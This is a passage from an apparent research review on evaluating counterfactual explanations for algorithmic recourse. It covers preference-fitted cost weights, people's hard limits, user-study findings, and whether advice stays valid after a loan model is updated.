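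The weights come from a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) and tested in simulation. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature i a strength β_i. In its basic form, the probability that a person would rather change feature i than feature j is

e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

The weight of a feature is −β_i, and the weighted distance multiplies each scaled change by its weight before adding them up.

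Suppose the loan applicant would rather save more than earn more in 73% of comparisons. Strengths of 0.5 for savings and −0.5 for income fit this, but converting them to weights gives savings a weight of −0.5, so saving more would lower the cost. Adding a large enough constant to both weights removes the negative value and still predicts 73%, but the choice of constant can reverse the order of B and C.

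| Constant added | Weight on income | Weight on savings | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.575 | 0.825 |

An evaluator can avoid the problem by fitting the weighted distance to the choices directly. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is modelled as 1/(1 + e^(cost₁ − cost₂)), and a program finds the non-negative weights that best fit the person's choices. This method also accounts for the size of each change.

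Weights cannot express a hard limit. In nine further scenarios, the interviewer increased the change in the preferred option step by step until the participant switched to the other option or refused both. One participant rejected any target credit score above 780, and another ruled out raising their income by more than 20%. Similarly, a loan applicant who cannot raise savings above 0.60 cannot use C, whatever the weights.

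Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and weights in the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity model. It discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits and picks the remaining option with the lowest weighted distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 93%). These 32 were the only scenarios, out of 369, in which the researchers judged both options to be within the person's limits. The result therefore tests the weights but not whether the limits improve predictions. The researchers acknowledge that they derived the model from the same data and that it needs testing on new people.

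Participants chose rounded targets, such as a monthly income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29, only about half the time, although the researchers had expected people to prefer them.

### Felt feasibility and computed plausibility

People's satisfaction is easier to predict from their other ratings than from computed measures. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed the ratings that 196 people gave to 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors were feasibility (whether the person could make the changes) and trust (whether they believed the changes would bring the desired outcome). On six-point scales, one extra point on either raised predicted satisfaction by about 0.36 points if the other ratings stayed the same, while an extra point for completeness raised it by 0.17. The model's R² was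 0.72 on counterfactuals not used to fit it.

That is much better than the result for the computed measures, but the comparison favours the ratings. The same person gave all the ratings, so a good general impression could raise every one. The researchers had also altered some counterfactuals to widen the range of quality, which makes differences easier to predict.

Advice that scores well on computed fit to the data may not be more useful to people. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), participants tried to grow a pack of imaginary aliens by choosing combinations of plants to feed them. After every second round, the game showed a choice that would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw one taken from the training data, which made it plausible by the computed definition.

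Among the 74 people in the analysis, the group shown the closest counterfactuals had larger alien packs by the last two of 12 rounds than the group shown plausible ones, although the researchers had expected the plausible ones to teach people more. The groups did not differ in how helpful or usable they found the explanations. The researchers suggest that people find a small change to their own choice more plausible than a typical record, but they did not ask participants about this. Participants could not know what a normal alien diet is, so the result may not apply to loan applicants, who have some idea of which incomes and savings go together.

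A range of values may help people more than a single point. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Those who saw counterfactual ranges made smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, and relied on the model more often when they had all the information about the house. Single-point counterfactuals had no significant effect. The researchers call ranges superior, but they found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so the evidence that ranges help more than single points is weak. Regions like those of Maragno and colleagues still protect people who don't carry out a change exactly, whether or not regions are easier to understand.

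### What ratings cannot test

People can judge whether advice is clear, how much effort it would take and whether it seems realistic, but not whether it will still work after the model is updated. In the loan example, an applicant who compares A and B sees two ordinary combinations of income and savings, and A takes less effort. The applicant cannot tell from these figures that A fails under three of the four changed models. Choosing methods by people's preferences alone could therefore favour fragile advice.

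The trust ratings in Domnich and colleagues' study have the same limitation. They measure whether people believe the advice will work, and a confidently worded letter could strengthen that belief without changing how many counterfactuals remain valid.

Preferences can also be a poor guide to results when the model stays the same. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship, and chose which courses each student should take before reapplying. They used either a counterfactual or a plain list of the main reasons for the refusal. Success rates were similar with both. But when the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, students advised using the counterfactual were accepted later, because the algorithm that produced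 it had no information about the timetable. Participants still liked the list of reasons least in every experiment.

There seems to be no published study of people who followed a counterfactual and were then refused again. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) named this situation, but Jiang and colleagues report that none of the robustness studies in their 2024 survey included user experiments. The closest evidence concerns people who use an AI system as a tool. According to research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and telling them about the update can help repair trust after a failure. An applicant who is refused again after spending a year raising their income has lost much more, and may react differently.

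One reason for the gap is that such an experiment is hard to stage. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) points out that participants would have to feel unfairly treated in a decision about their own lives. A smaller experiment is feasible. Participants could do paid work to meet a stated target. The program would then accept one group and refuse the other, with the explanation that "the model was updated". The researcher would then offer both groups new advice and count how many people in each group follow it. Detecting a fall in that share from 60% to 45% with 80% power would take about 170 people per group.

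### What an evaluator can do now

An evaluator with access to applicants, or to people like them, can ask each person for their limits and then have them choose between pairs of options. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) makes a similar distinction between hard constraints and soft preferences. The evaluator should fit personal weights to some of each person's choices, then check whether those weights predict the remaining choices better than plain distance does. If they do, the results table can include the weighted cost and the share of recommendations that fall within each person's limits. Otherwise, plain distance is the safer measure.

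Few evaluators can question hundreds of people, but they may be able to use language models to extend a small sample. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) found that methods based on the Bradley–Terry model gave the best cost functions, but only when language models supplied additional comparisons.

Language models can also stand in for participants when comparing types of explanation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five user studies, including the one by Tominaga and colleagues. They compared rankings, because a model's ratings can be too high or too low and still put explanations in the right order. The order can be wrong, though, when the model's errors on two explanations differ by more than people's ratings of them do. If people rate two explanations 4.0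 and 4.5, and the model overrates the first by 0.7 and the second by 0.1, it ranks the first higher. The researchers recommend tests with language models as a complement to user studies.

The same paper defines the value of a recommendation by multiplying whether each person follows it by the benefit if they do, then averaging over people. An evaluator can use this definition to combine user studies with tests on changed models. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants would follow easier advice that still works half the time after the model changes, and 45 would follow harder advice that still works 95% of the time. If whether the advice still works does not depend on who follows it, the easier advice gets 30 people a loan, while another 30 follow it and are refused again. The harder advice gets about 43 people a loan, and about two are refused again. In practice, the people most willing to act may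 be those whose recommended changes are smallest and most likely to stop working, so the evaluator should multiply whether each person follows the advice by that person's benefit before averaging.
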